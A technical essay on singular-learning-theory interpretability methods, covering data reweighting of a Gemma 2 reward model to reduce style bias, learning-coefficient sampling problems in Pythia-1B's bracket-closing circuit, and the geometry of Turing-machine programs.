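To grow a new fin, the researchers changed the training text so that each closing curly bracket had a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 brackets. A fin of delimiters, such as brackets, then appeared on the map, ordered by how many delimiters came before each token. The network trained on the changed text had almost the same loss on the original text as the original network.

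The comparison is weaker in the experiment that grows a structure, although growing one sounds like a harder test than removing one. Wang and Murfet drew the new network's map from the altered text and the original network's map from the original text. The original text contains far fewer long runs of brackets, so such a fin was unlikely to appear in the original network's map. One might have appeared if they had drawn that map from the altered text, without retraining the network. The spacing experiment doesn't have this problem, because both maps use the same kind of text.

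Neither experiment settles whether the network counts spaces or brackets, because other ways of responding to long runs would also depend on seeing them during training.

### Style bias in a reward model

Those networks are tiny. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet apply the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model gives a score to an answer, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and its loss on a pair is

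−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and σ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reward models tend to favour long answers with lots of formatting, partly because people often choose the longer answer in the training pairs.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork dataset. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which has three versions of each test pair. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one in the Easy version, the styles match in Normal, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

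Their observables were the losses on these three versions, and not the losses of separate components. The experiment therefore tests the link from data to behaviour, and leaves open which part of the network changed. They asked for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2, and gave training pair j the weight

1 + α · (χ† · dμ)ⱼ

with α = 250. About 5.3% of the pairs ended up with a negative weight. For those, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight without its sign. They describe this as a heuristic, since it doesn't have quite the same effect as a negative weight.

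They also tried a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each version of five kinds of task. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark that is not used to calculate the weights.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
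| Reweighted, fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The method worked as intended, since the researchers had asked for a higher loss on Easy. The model relied less on style, but it did not get better at judging answers overall, because its accuracy fell about as much where style had helped as it rose where style had been misleading. The gain on Hard was 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for code.

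The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but not a fully independent one, because they looked at it when they chose their targets and α.

The requested changes were about as large as the losses themselves, so the linear approximation can't explain why the method worked at this strength. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the calculated direction's usefulness as an empirical finding. They used the pseudo-inverse without the ridge correction.

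The most convincing evidence of cause comes from a side effect. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer rather than refuse. With the three-loss target, accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

The researchers suspected that the drop in accuracy came from training pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal and the chosen answer is at least twice as long. There were 2,112 such pairs, less than 3% of the total, and their average weight was 0.27. When the researchers set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on Hard stayed at about 14 points.

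The training-pair weights from the 9B model also work for other Gemma 2 models. Using them to train the 2B and 27B versions raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 and 13.6 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Transfer within the Gemma family is useful because the original measurement took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. It also suggests that the weights describe the training pairs at least as much as one network.

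### Would a simpler choice of data do as well?

Length is the most obvious shortcut, so the researchers tested it by reweighting pairs by length alone. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard but fell to 46.3% on Easy, and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. The researchers conclude that patterning does more than penalise long answers.

The comparison is not very fair to the length rule, the simpler method. The weights from patterning have a standard deviation of 0.56. The length rule lowers a pair's weight by about 2.5 for each standard deviation by which its chosen answer is longer than usual relative to the rejected one. Weights reach about −1.5 before a cutoff leaves more extreme pairs unchanged. Changes this large are likely to overshoot. The researchers searched over targets and strengths for patterning, but ran the length rule once without tuning its strength. They acknowledge that a weaker length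 rule might give a better trade-off.

The other comparison is with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model and needs no training. Its best published gains on Hard are 10.3 points, or 13.2 when it picks the features using RM-Bench itself, but these come from different reward models. Patterning is therefore competitive, but the comparison doesn't show that it would outperform SteerRM on the same model.

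Ordinary influence functions would be a closer method to compare with patterning. Wang and Murfet had distinguished the two because patterning targets a network's internal structure, but the reward-model experiment targets losses on test examples, as influence functions usually do. The researchers don't report what happens when the weights come from influence functions.

Another option is to add data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that fine-tuning on artificial pairs built to counter particular biases reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss of overall performance on RewardBench. The measures differ too much to say whether this or patterning works better. Fine-tuning on such pairs doesn't require sampling from a posterior, but someone has to know which biases to counter, whereas patterning needs only a benchmark on which the bias shows up.

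A reward model that scores better on a benchmark may also not produce a better chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty during training shortened a language model's answers, as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate. Wang, Donoway and Murfet have not yet trained a chatbot with their reweighted reward models, but they suggest using a chatbot's behaviour as the target in future work.

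## Do the measurements agree with a circuit found by other means?

Retraining tests whether the indicated data matter, but not whether the measurements identify the right components. Testing that requires a network in which interventions have already shown which components produce the behavior being studied. Wang and colleagues had such a network, a transformer with sixteen heads. In a 2026 preprint, Ji and colleagues compared the measurements with the results of interventions in Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP). They used all 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000.

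### A circuit for closing brackets

The task is to close nested brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". A simple procedure solves this by putting each opening bracket on top of a stack and removing it when its closing bracket appears. The researchers therefore knew what a correct solution must track at every position.

Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. At the end of training, its top prediction was right at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four kinds of closing bracket, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

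The researchers identified the circuit and its components' roles without using any learning coefficient. They set each component's output to zero in turn, then restored components to an ablated network until it had recovered 80% of the contrast, which is the logit of the correct closing bracket minus the logit of a wrong one. Attention patterns, path patching and linear probes (formulas fitted to estimate a quantity, such as nesting depth, from the residual stream) helped them assign roles to 26 components. The early components encode the current token and update the stack, later heads read which type of bracket is needed, and the last few MLPs shape the prediction.

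The researchers checked these roles on new strings. When they removed the directions that encode the stack from the outputs of eight early components, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that these components carry the stack, but the account of the circuit is incomplete, because the network retained only 76% of its contrast when the researchers kept just the directions they could name.

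### Samples that leave the checkpoint behind

The LLC describes the weights near a checkpoint, so the sampler should stay near it, but in Pythia-1B it moved far away. Each SGLD step adds noise with a variance equal to the step size, and Ji and colleagues first sampled heads with 160 steps of size 0.000025. Noise alone then spreads each weight by √(160 · 0.000025), or 0.063, which is about 2.6 times the size of a typical weight. The median movement they measured across five components and the whole network was 4.8 times that size. When all the weights could move, the loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 nats expected from guessing at random among the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary.

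Those runs had a very weak pull toward the checkpoint, so the researchers repeated them with the reference software's standard settings, γ = 100 and nβ = 636. Even at the smaller of two step sizes, the weights moved by about three times their typical size, and none of the 48 chains ended at weights that preserved the network's predictions. Nearly all the estimates were negative, with a median of −172, because the sampler had in effect fine-tuned the network on the brackets.

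A stronger pull does not solve the problem. On its own, a pull of strength γ lets a weight spread by about 1/√γ, so holding the spread to 5% of a typical weight requires a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss barely influences the sampler, and the samples come almost entirely from the prior, a Gaussian around the checkpoint that does not depend on the data.

Hitchcock and Hoogland had already acknowledged a gap between theory and practice. The theory defines the estimator on a bounded neighbourhood in which the checkpoint has the lowest loss. In practice, researchers use a Gaussian pull toward the checkpoint, with no boundary, and the Pythia-1B runs show how far a sampler can move without one.

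It is less clear how many earlier results this affects. Ji and colleagues ran plain SGLD and report no runs with the RMSProp version that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which estimated coefficients for other Pythia models, used a sampler of that kind. Adaptive step sizes may help, but they don't change the distribution the sampler is meant to draw from. With γ = 100, a weight that doesn't affect the loss can spread by 0.1 under that distribution, about four times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Even a perfect sampler could therefore move many weights a long way.

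The same question applies to susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues also estimate from local SGLD samples. Ji and colleagues did not test susceptibilities. The developers of the earlier methods do not appear to have published a reply yet.

### Keeping the draws where predictions hold

Their remedy is to set an explicit limit on how much the network's predictions may change. For each component at each checkpoint, the procedure is as follows:

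1. Measure every movement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix at the end of training. A radius of r = 0.1 means that weights typically move by 10% of that size.
2. Draw 128 random directions and move the component's weights both ways along each, which gives 256 draws.
3. Keep a draw only if the predictions stay nearly the same at the full movement, at half of it and at a quarter of it. The KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions may be at most 0.02 nats, the loss may change by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy may change by at most two percentage points. No matrix may move by more than half its typical size.
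4. Give each remaining draw the weight exp(−τK), where K is its divergence and τ plays the role of nβ, and average.

For the 26 circuit components and seven others, all 256 draws passed step 3 in 88.5% of component–checkpoint pairs at r = 0.1, but in only 18% at r = 0.4.

Step 4 is reliable only when the weights it assigns are nearly equal, so these draws are also close to plain Gaussian noise. Ji and colleagues objected to strongly localized SGLD for this reason. Their version is still useful because they can interpret the average. Near the checkpoint, K is almost exactly quadratic, and its average over Gaussian noise is r²A. A is half the sum of the component's curvatures, which they call the Fisher trace because the curvatures of K form the Fisher information matrix. The estimated LLC is then τr²A, so it contains the same information as the Fisher trace.

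Cullen and colleagues point out that, away from a minimum, positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the ordinary Hessian trace. For example, the loss x² − y² has a trace of zero although it is curved in both directions. The Fisher trace avoids this problem because it uses the curvature of the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. That divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't fall below zero, so none of its curvatures there are negative.

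For larger values of τ, the researchers don't sample at all. They estimate how a component's curvatures μ are distributed and put them into the formula for quadratic losses from earlier, with nβ = τ and γ = 1/r²:

estimate = ½ · Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

At τr² = 1,000,000, any direction with a curvature well above one millionth contributes almost exactly 1/2. They call this the large-temperature count, although it uses a large *inverse* temperature. Of the two measures, it is closer to the idea behind the LLC, but at this setting a tenfold increase in τr² still makes it about four times larger.

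### Constraint and effect size

The trace and the count can behave very differently, as a one-weight example from Ji and colleagues shows. Suppose a component has a single weight θ, with a trained value of 1, and the network's output is a bell curve with mean sθ and variance 1. The divergence is

K = ½s²(θ − 1)²

This is quadratic in θ for every nonzero s, so the exact LLC is always 1/2. Setting θ to zero removes the component and gives K = ½s², which can be any positive number.

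| s | Effect of removing the component | Fisher trace A | Estimate at τr² = 10 | Estimate at τr² = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exact coefficient shows that the data constrain this weight, but not how much the loss depends on it. If training raised s from 0.1 to 10, ablating the component would have 10,000 times the effect, while its coefficient would stay the same. The trace tracks this effect exactly here because the example has only one direction and a perfectly quadratic loss.

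Neither measure has a sign, so neither shows whether a component helps or hurts. In Pythia-1B, the last three MLPs write evidence against the correct bracket on average, and removing this evidence from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. To make the comparison fair, Ji and colleagues measured ablation effects by the KL divergence between the normal and ablated networks' predictions, which is also unsigned.

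### Does the geometry change when the component's role changes?

For each component, the researchers compared changes in geometry from one checkpoint to the next with changes in ablation effect. They ranked both series, removed what they could predict from the network's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and correlated what remained. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in order, and 0 means none. For the count and the gain measure described below, they also removed what they could predict from the Fisher trace.

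| Measure | Component's own ablation effect | Median ablation effect across the network | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, other 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

All values are medians over components. The Fisher trace is mainly evidence about when components in general become more or less important. It correlated positively with the component's own ablation history for 97% of components, but replacing that history with the median for the whole network barely lowers the correlation, as the second column shows. The trace does contain some local information, because pairing it with the ablation history of a randomly chosen other component gave a correlation of only 0.26, but this is a weak basis for saying which component changed.

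Much of the change in a component's geometry also comes from weights outside it. Ji and colleagues split the network's weights into the component's own, those in earlier layers, and the rest. They built hybrid networks by taking each group from either the older or the newer of two checkpoints, then compared all eight combinations to divide each change in the Fisher trace among the three groups. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, the earlier layers for 35%, and the remaining weights, which mostly determine how the network uses the component's output, for 44%.

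The late rise in the trace is an even clearer case. From step 8,000 on, changes in the earlier layers accounted for the whole rise in the typical component, while changes in its own weights would have lowered the trace. The hybrids are somewhat artificial because they combine parts that never trained together, and their loss can differ from a real checkpoint's by up to 0.2 nats. Even so, they show in a language model that a rise in a component's coefficient need not mean that the component itself changed, which the curve y = −x² showed earlier in principle.

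The count tracked ablation changes poorly inside the bracket circuit, although its low correlation with the network-wide median makes it look better suited to locating a change. Its correlation with ablation changes was only 0.09 inside the circuit, compared with 0.47 outside it, and the gap remained when the researchers looked at heads and MLPs separately. They explain that, as in the one-weight example, a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions that the data already constrain, which shows up in the trace but not in the count. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the count, which is the measure closest to the LLC, misses most of the growth of the one circuit that the researchers had identified.

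The gain Fisher is by far the most accurate of the three. It measures how sharply the predictions change when we multiply a component's output by 1 + g, for a small g. After the researchers controlled for it, the Fisher trace had almost no correlation with ablation effects (0.07). This isn't very surprising, since setting g to −1 is exactly zero-ablation, which makes the gain Fisher in effect a gentle ablation. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence about learning coefficients. It may still be the more practical tool, because it needs no sampling and no choice of replacement for the component's output.

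### Ranking the components of the finished network

At the final checkpoint, the researchers estimated the LLC of all 144 components with a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move so that it draws from the intended distribution. They used r = 0.1 and τ = 1,000, and every run passed their convergence checks. The rank correlation between these estimates and the effects of zero-ablation was 0.64. It was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs, so the agreement doesn't come only from differences between the two types.

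On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was −0.18. That sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text. Reducing each output by 1% instead of removing it gave a correlation of 0.19, so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the weak correlation. A better explanation is that an ablation changes the network in one direction, while the coefficient averages over all the directions in which the component's weights can move.

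The correlations with ablation, 0.64 on artificial brackets and 0.16 on natural ones, depend heavily on how we measure distance between weights. In a second version, the random movements had the same absolute size for every weight instead of a size relative to each matrix, and the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The exact LLC would be the same in both versions. The two versions also used different overall scales, and neither version is obviously right, so these correlations are not fixed properties of the network.

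Ablation results also depend on what replaces the removed output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all eight first-layer heads with zero, the contrast on artificial brackets fell by 1.78, half its normal value. When they used each head's average output at the same position instead, it fell by only 0.14. The heads' outputs at a given position apparently depend little on which brackets came before, so the average preserves most of what they contribute. The two methods' rankings of single components, though, agreed equally well with the LLC.

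### Components that can replace each other

Ablating one component at a time can miss a whole group if its members do the same job. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the function

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

at a = 1 and b = 1, where f is 1. Setting a to zero leaves f = b = 1, and setting b to zero leaves f = a = 1. Setting both to zero gives 0. Either part is enough on its own, so removing one changes nothing.

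Learning coefficients restricted to one part miss the group too. Write u = a − 1 and v = b − 1. Then f = 1 − uv, and the squared error is u²v². If we freeze either weight at its trained value, the error is zero wherever the other one moves, so each restricted coefficient is 0. If both can move, the low-loss region is a cross-shaped area around the two axes. Inside the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, its area is

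V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The joint coefficient equals the exponent, 1/2, and the logarithm means that the multiplicity is 2. The joint coefficient therefore detects a constraint that neither single coefficient detects. Curvature does not detect it either, because every second derivative of u²v² is zero at the trained weights.

Redundancy can also make a joint coefficient smaller than the sum of its parts, instead of larger. For the earlier loss (u + v)², each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 on its own, and so does the pair.

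The eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B are a real example of a redundant group. At step 32,000, ablating all of them lowered the contrast by 2.80, but the drops from ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. At the end of training, the joint drop was 1.56 and the single drops added up to 1.33. The contrast without ablation was almost the same at both checkpoints, so the heads became less redundant with little change in this measure of performance.

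Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their single ablation effects, and 0.03 with changes in their joint effect. These two numbers exaggerate the difference because the first uses KL divergence and the second uses contrast. With contrast for both, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their uncertainty intervals overlap. The summed traces clearly don't track the joint effect, but with contrast they don't track the single effects very well either.

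Letting all eight heads vary together gave a joint LLC estimate that showed no sign of the redundancy when it was strongest, at least at the three checkpoints that the researchers measured. At the final checkpoint, the joint estimate was 3.90, or 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. At step 32,000, where ablation showed far more redundancy, the gap was only about 2%, small enough to be sampling error.

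This is probably because of the temperature. At these settings the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, and a group's trace is the sum of its members' traces, however the members interact. The exact joint coefficient could behave differently, as it does for u²v², but nobody can yet estimate it at this scale.

Ji and colleagues got slightly better agreement with a separate measure of pairs. They scaled two components' outputs together and measured the part of the response that neither could produce alone. For 43 pairs from the circuit, including all 28 pairs of first-layer heads, this quantity had a median correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with the interaction between the two components' ablations. The median was about 0.05 for matched pairs from across the network. The result held on three fresh sets of strings, but the association is weak, and the measure is not a learning coefficient.

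### Does the coefficient add anything to curvature?

In theory it does, because the exact LLC also registers constraints that have no curvature, as in the example u²v².

Sampling adds almost nothing to what curvature measures at the scales where Ji and colleagues consider their samples reliable. Their LLC estimates at the final checkpoint ranked components almost identically to the Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. They also calculated how much the first correction beyond curvature would change the estimate at larger values of τ. The median change was 0.03% at τr² = 10,000. Researchers working in this range could compute the curvatures directly instead of sampling.

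Their method favours this outcome, though. Halving the radius divides the quadratic part of the loss by four and the next part, which grows with the fourth power of the radius, by sixteen. Confining the draws to a small region therefore leaves little besides curvature to measure. At r = 0.4, the quartic part reached 9.5% of the estimates that passed the reliability checks, but many draws there no longer preserve the predictions.

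The samples that moved far from the checkpoint also contained some signal. Their average loss correlated with the quartic part of the loss (0.50) but not with the Fisher trace (−0.07). It also correlated with how well a probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket (0.46), which no local measure did. But changes in these two quantities from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so they may just share a slow trend. The probe also gives one curve for the whole network, so we can't use it to tell which component is responsible.

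This may bear on the two-layer transformer, where the coefficient separated the heads more clearly than the Hessian trace did. Perhaps the sampler also moved far from the checkpoint there and so picked up something beyond curvature. Testing this would require measuring how far those samples moved and comparing the estimates with curvature on the same draws.

### One network and one kind of string

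Ji and colleagues list the main limits of their study as its use of one model, one artificial task, mostly one set of strings, and one fixed way of scaling the weights. Repeating the measurements for 33 components on new strings gave nearly the same results, so the choice of strings matters little. For seven components, they also scaled movements by the size of the weights at each checkpoint instead of at the end of training. The two versions of the Fisher trace's history had a median correlation of only 0.60, so the scaling matters more than the choice of strings.

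The components' roles also shifted during training, but the researchers treat the same 26 components as the circuit at every checkpoint. On a simpler version of the task with two kinds of bracket, one head in the eighth layer helped at step 1,000, but by step 32,000 removing it improved the contrast. The weak results for circuit components might be different if the circuit were identified separately at each stage.

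Pythia-1B also acquires the skill gradually and only in part, and after step 512 its public checkpoints are at least several hundred steps apart. The study is therefore a poor test of whether these measurements can locate an abrupt change. Like most of this research, it was also done on a finished training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

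## Why do component and data not reveal what the new structure computes?

Suppose the measurements have worked perfectly. We know that head 1:5 of the two-layer transformer changed during stage LM4, and that it did so in response to closing brackets. We still don't know how the head chooses a bracket. At least four procedures fit the description, and they give different answers on two short strings:

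| Procedure | After "( [" | After "( [ ]" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a stack and close the bracket on top | ] | ) |
| Count the open brackets of each kind and close a kind that is still open | ] or ) | ) |
| Close the most recent opening bracket in the text | ] | ] |
| Predict the most frequent closing bracket | ) | ) |

All four procedures predict a round bracket after "(see above", and much of ordinary text is probably that simple. With only one kind of bracket, a count works as well as a stack. The two strings in the table separate these four procedures, but not every variant of them. For example, a stack with room for only two brackets would pass both tests but fail on deeper nesting.

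Length can also matter. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), networks trained on random strings of 40 zeros and ones did much worse when the test strings had a different distribution, possibly because they had associated the count with position, since low counts mostly occur early in a random string. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), which used strings of brackets, networks that did well on strings like those in training were far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length.

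Interventions can also distinguish between the candidates. If the head relies on a stack, something in the residual stream should record which kind of bracket is on top. Changing that record from square to round, without changing the text, should change the predicted closing bracket. Ji and colleagues note that trained networks can carry variables that a probe can read but the network doesn't use, so finding the record with a probe isn't enough. They also cite work showing that networks can solve bracket tasks without the attention patterns one would expect from a stack.

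Susceptibilities could help here if the probe data included strings like "( [ ]", because heads that use different procedures should help with different strings. But someone would need a list of candidate procedures to think of including such strings.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

A controlled version of this problem comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules are of interest:

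- Equal-Count accepts the string if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested accepts it if, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

Equal-Count and Nested disagree on the string "())(". Equal-Count accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind, but Nested rejects it because the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones after three symbols. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could get every label right with either rule. The researchers then tested the networks on the strings they had left out. A network's rejection rate, the share of these strings it rejects, should be 0 if it follows Equal-Count and 1 if it follows Nested.

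All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind. On the left-out strings, most fell into two groups, one with a rejection rate near 0 and one with a high rate. A third group, which nobody had designed the task to produce, accepted a left-out string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. These networks can't have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on data like the training data.

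In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet used 30 of these networks to test whether they could control which of the two intended rules a network learns by changing its training data. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so a Bayesian learner's preference depends mainly on their LLCs. To leading order, an LLC difference of Δλ changes the odds between two solutions by a factor of n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1/2, the odds shift by a factor of 100 toward the solution with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore planned to find strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's, and to add more of them to the training data.

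They measured the susceptibility of each whole network to 1,024 training strings. They averaged the values over the three networks with the highest rejection rates, did the same for the three with the lowest, and subtracted. When the two sets of susceptibilities have the same overall size, the pseudo-inverse gives weights proportional to this gap. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding them should raise the LLC of the Nested networks.
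- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to be ahead for more of the string than opening ones. Adding them should raise the LLC of the Equal-Count networks.

Both rules reject both kinds of string, so a network can't learn from the new data which rule the researchers want. Wang and Murfet generated many more strings of each kind, replaced ordinary false strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. They also estimated the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on each version.

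| Training data | LLC of Nested networks | LLC of Equal-Count networks | Mean rejection rate of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises substantially | Hardly changes | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Falls a lot | Falls less | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings added, the LLC rose where the researchers had predicted and did not change elsewhere, and all 100 new networks then learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings also pushed training in the intended direction, but they did so by making both solutions simpler, especially Nested, when they had been expected to make Equal-Count more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a linear approximation. That seems likely, because the added strings made up about 70% of the false examples in the "almost equal" dataset, compared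 with more than a third in the "almost nested" one.

The experiment did not include networks trained on false strings chosen in a simpler way, so it is hard to say how much the susceptibilities contributed. It also does not test whether susceptibilities can locate a component, because all the weights varied in these measurements.

The LLC separates the two solutions because it rises on the "almost nested" data for one group of networks and not for the other. But these values don't show that one group checks the order of the brackets. Wang and Murfet knew that because Li and colleagues had designed the task around two rules and had tested every network on strings from outside the training distribution. Wang and Murfet had already used those test results to choose which networks to compare.

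Someone without the test results might still have got a hint from the strings with the largest gaps. A person who sees many correctly nested strings with two extra brackets at the end would probably think about nesting. But the hint is partial, because the most extreme strings on the "almost equal" side were true ones with no pattern the researchers could describe. They worked instead with the false ones, which were nearly as extreme.

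The rule names are also only approximate. The three networks that represented Nested rejected about 91% of the badly nested strings, so they don't compute exactly the Nested rule.

### Same outputs, different geometry

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of instructions, and shows that two programs with identical outputs can have different local geometry. This is the best answer to the objection that the coefficient reflects only a network's behaviour and so could never distinguish two ways of computing the same thing.

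A program is a discrete object, so it has no neighbourhood to measure. Murfet and Troiani create one by letting a universal machine, which runs other programs from a written description, misread that description with small probabilities. These probabilities serve as the weights, and at the original program they are all zero. In place of the loss they mostly use

H(w) = Σ q(x) · P(wrong output on x)²

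where the sum runs over the inputs x and q(x) is the probability of each. They prove that H has the same learning coefficient as the loss.

In a simplified example, a program answers a question by looking up one stored bit, and each reading of the bit is wrong with probability w. The program is wrong with the same probability, so H = w² and the LLC is 1/2. A second program reads the bit three times and takes the majority. It is wrong only if at least two readings fail, which has probability 3w² − 2w³, so H is about 9w⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. Without reading errors, the two programs always give the same answer. A Bayesian learner with enough data would still favour the second, because error correction lets w move further from zero with little increase in H.

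For real programs, Murfet and Troiani count the errors. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of entry i makes the output on x wrong. Then the curvature of H at the program is

½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x)]

with the average taken over inputs. If misreading an entry never matters, its row is zero and the direction is flat. If misreading either of two entries spoils the same inputs, a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The geometry therefore reflects which parts of a program matter for the same inputs.

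They work this out for a machine that accepts strings of As and Bs containing at least one A. The machine runs for two steps on each of the six strings of length one or two. Its instructions can go wrong in 30 ways. Of these, 24 have no effect to second order, and two combinations of the other six cancel, which leaves four curved directions. In one of the cancelling pairs, the first error makes the machine reject when it should accept, and the second makes it stay put when it should move right. Both errors matter only for the string BA. One of the four curved directions is a single error in the instruction for reading an A in the accepting state. The machine needs that instruction for every string that begins with A.

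This is the strongest case for thinking that geometry contains information about algorithms as well as outputs. For neural networks, this idea remains a hypothesis, which Murfet and Troiani call structural Bayesianism. They point out that a program's internal structure has no general formal definition to compare the geometry with, so their evidence consists of worked examples. The geometry they assign to a program also depends on the universal machine that runs it and on the time limit.

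### Telling apart is easier than describing

To describe an algorithm from its geometry, we would have to work backwards from the shape of the loss to the computation. The bit-reading example shows why this can fail. A third program could read the bit once and give the opposite answer, on a task where the opposite answer is correct. It is wrong with probability w, so H is again w². The first and third programs have the same LLC and the same H at every w, but they never give the same answer.

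A weight-refined LLC can also change while the output stays the same, as it did along the curve y = −x². So comparing two heads' coefficients is not enough to tell whether they are doing the same thing.

Murfet and Troiani started with a known program and could interpret its curved directions because each one corresponded to an entry in the instruction table, such as "on reading A, accept". The weights of an attention head have no such labels, and nobody has catalogued which computations produce which geometry. Building such a catalogue would require networks whose computations researchers had already worked out by other means.

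Susceptibilities reveal somewhat more than a single coefficient because each row of a response matrix corresponds to a particular token in a particular context. They would distinguish the first and third programs, whose training examples have opposite answers. But if two procedures agree on all the sampled data, researchers still have to interpret the differences in their responses, and the parenthesis networks show how much outside knowledge that can involve.

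### What counts as internal structure?

Some of the disagreement over how much these measurements explain comes from two different ideas of what there is to explain.

Baker and colleagues take their notion of internal structure from condensed-matter physics, where it can mean whatever causes the patterns in a material's responses to outside disturbances. For a network, the disturbances are shifts in the data and the responses are susceptibilities. To first order, the network's structure is then the pattern in the response matrix. On this view, PCA has found a structure when it groups the bracket heads together and pairs them with closing delimiters, even though nobody knows how those heads choose a bracket.

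This idea is attractive mainly because it doesn't require guessing the mechanism first. A clean mechanism may not exist. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that the algorithms in trained networks often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. If a head works partly as a stack and partly as a list of common phrases, it is a mistake to insist on one name for what it does, but its responses can still be measured. The retraining experiments showed that these responses are useful even without a name.

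Ji and colleagues require a circuit hypothesis to name the components, the variables that each one reads and writes, and the operations that produce one variable from another. For brackets, the variables include the nesting depth, the kind of bracket on top of the stack and the distance back to it. Researchers then have to intervene on the variables to show that the network uses them. Ji and colleagues state that geometric measurements alone can't identify which computation a change reflects.

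The best argument for this stricter standard is that such a hypothesis makes predictions that could prove false in cases nobody has measured. If the head uses the top of a stack, then changing the top must change the closing bracket, at any depth and after any text. A response pattern makes no such prediction about data outside the sample. But as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, researchers assemble these accounts by hand for one task and one checkpoint at a time, and the results depend on the intervention they choose. It is also much less clear what the variables would be for flattery than for brackets.

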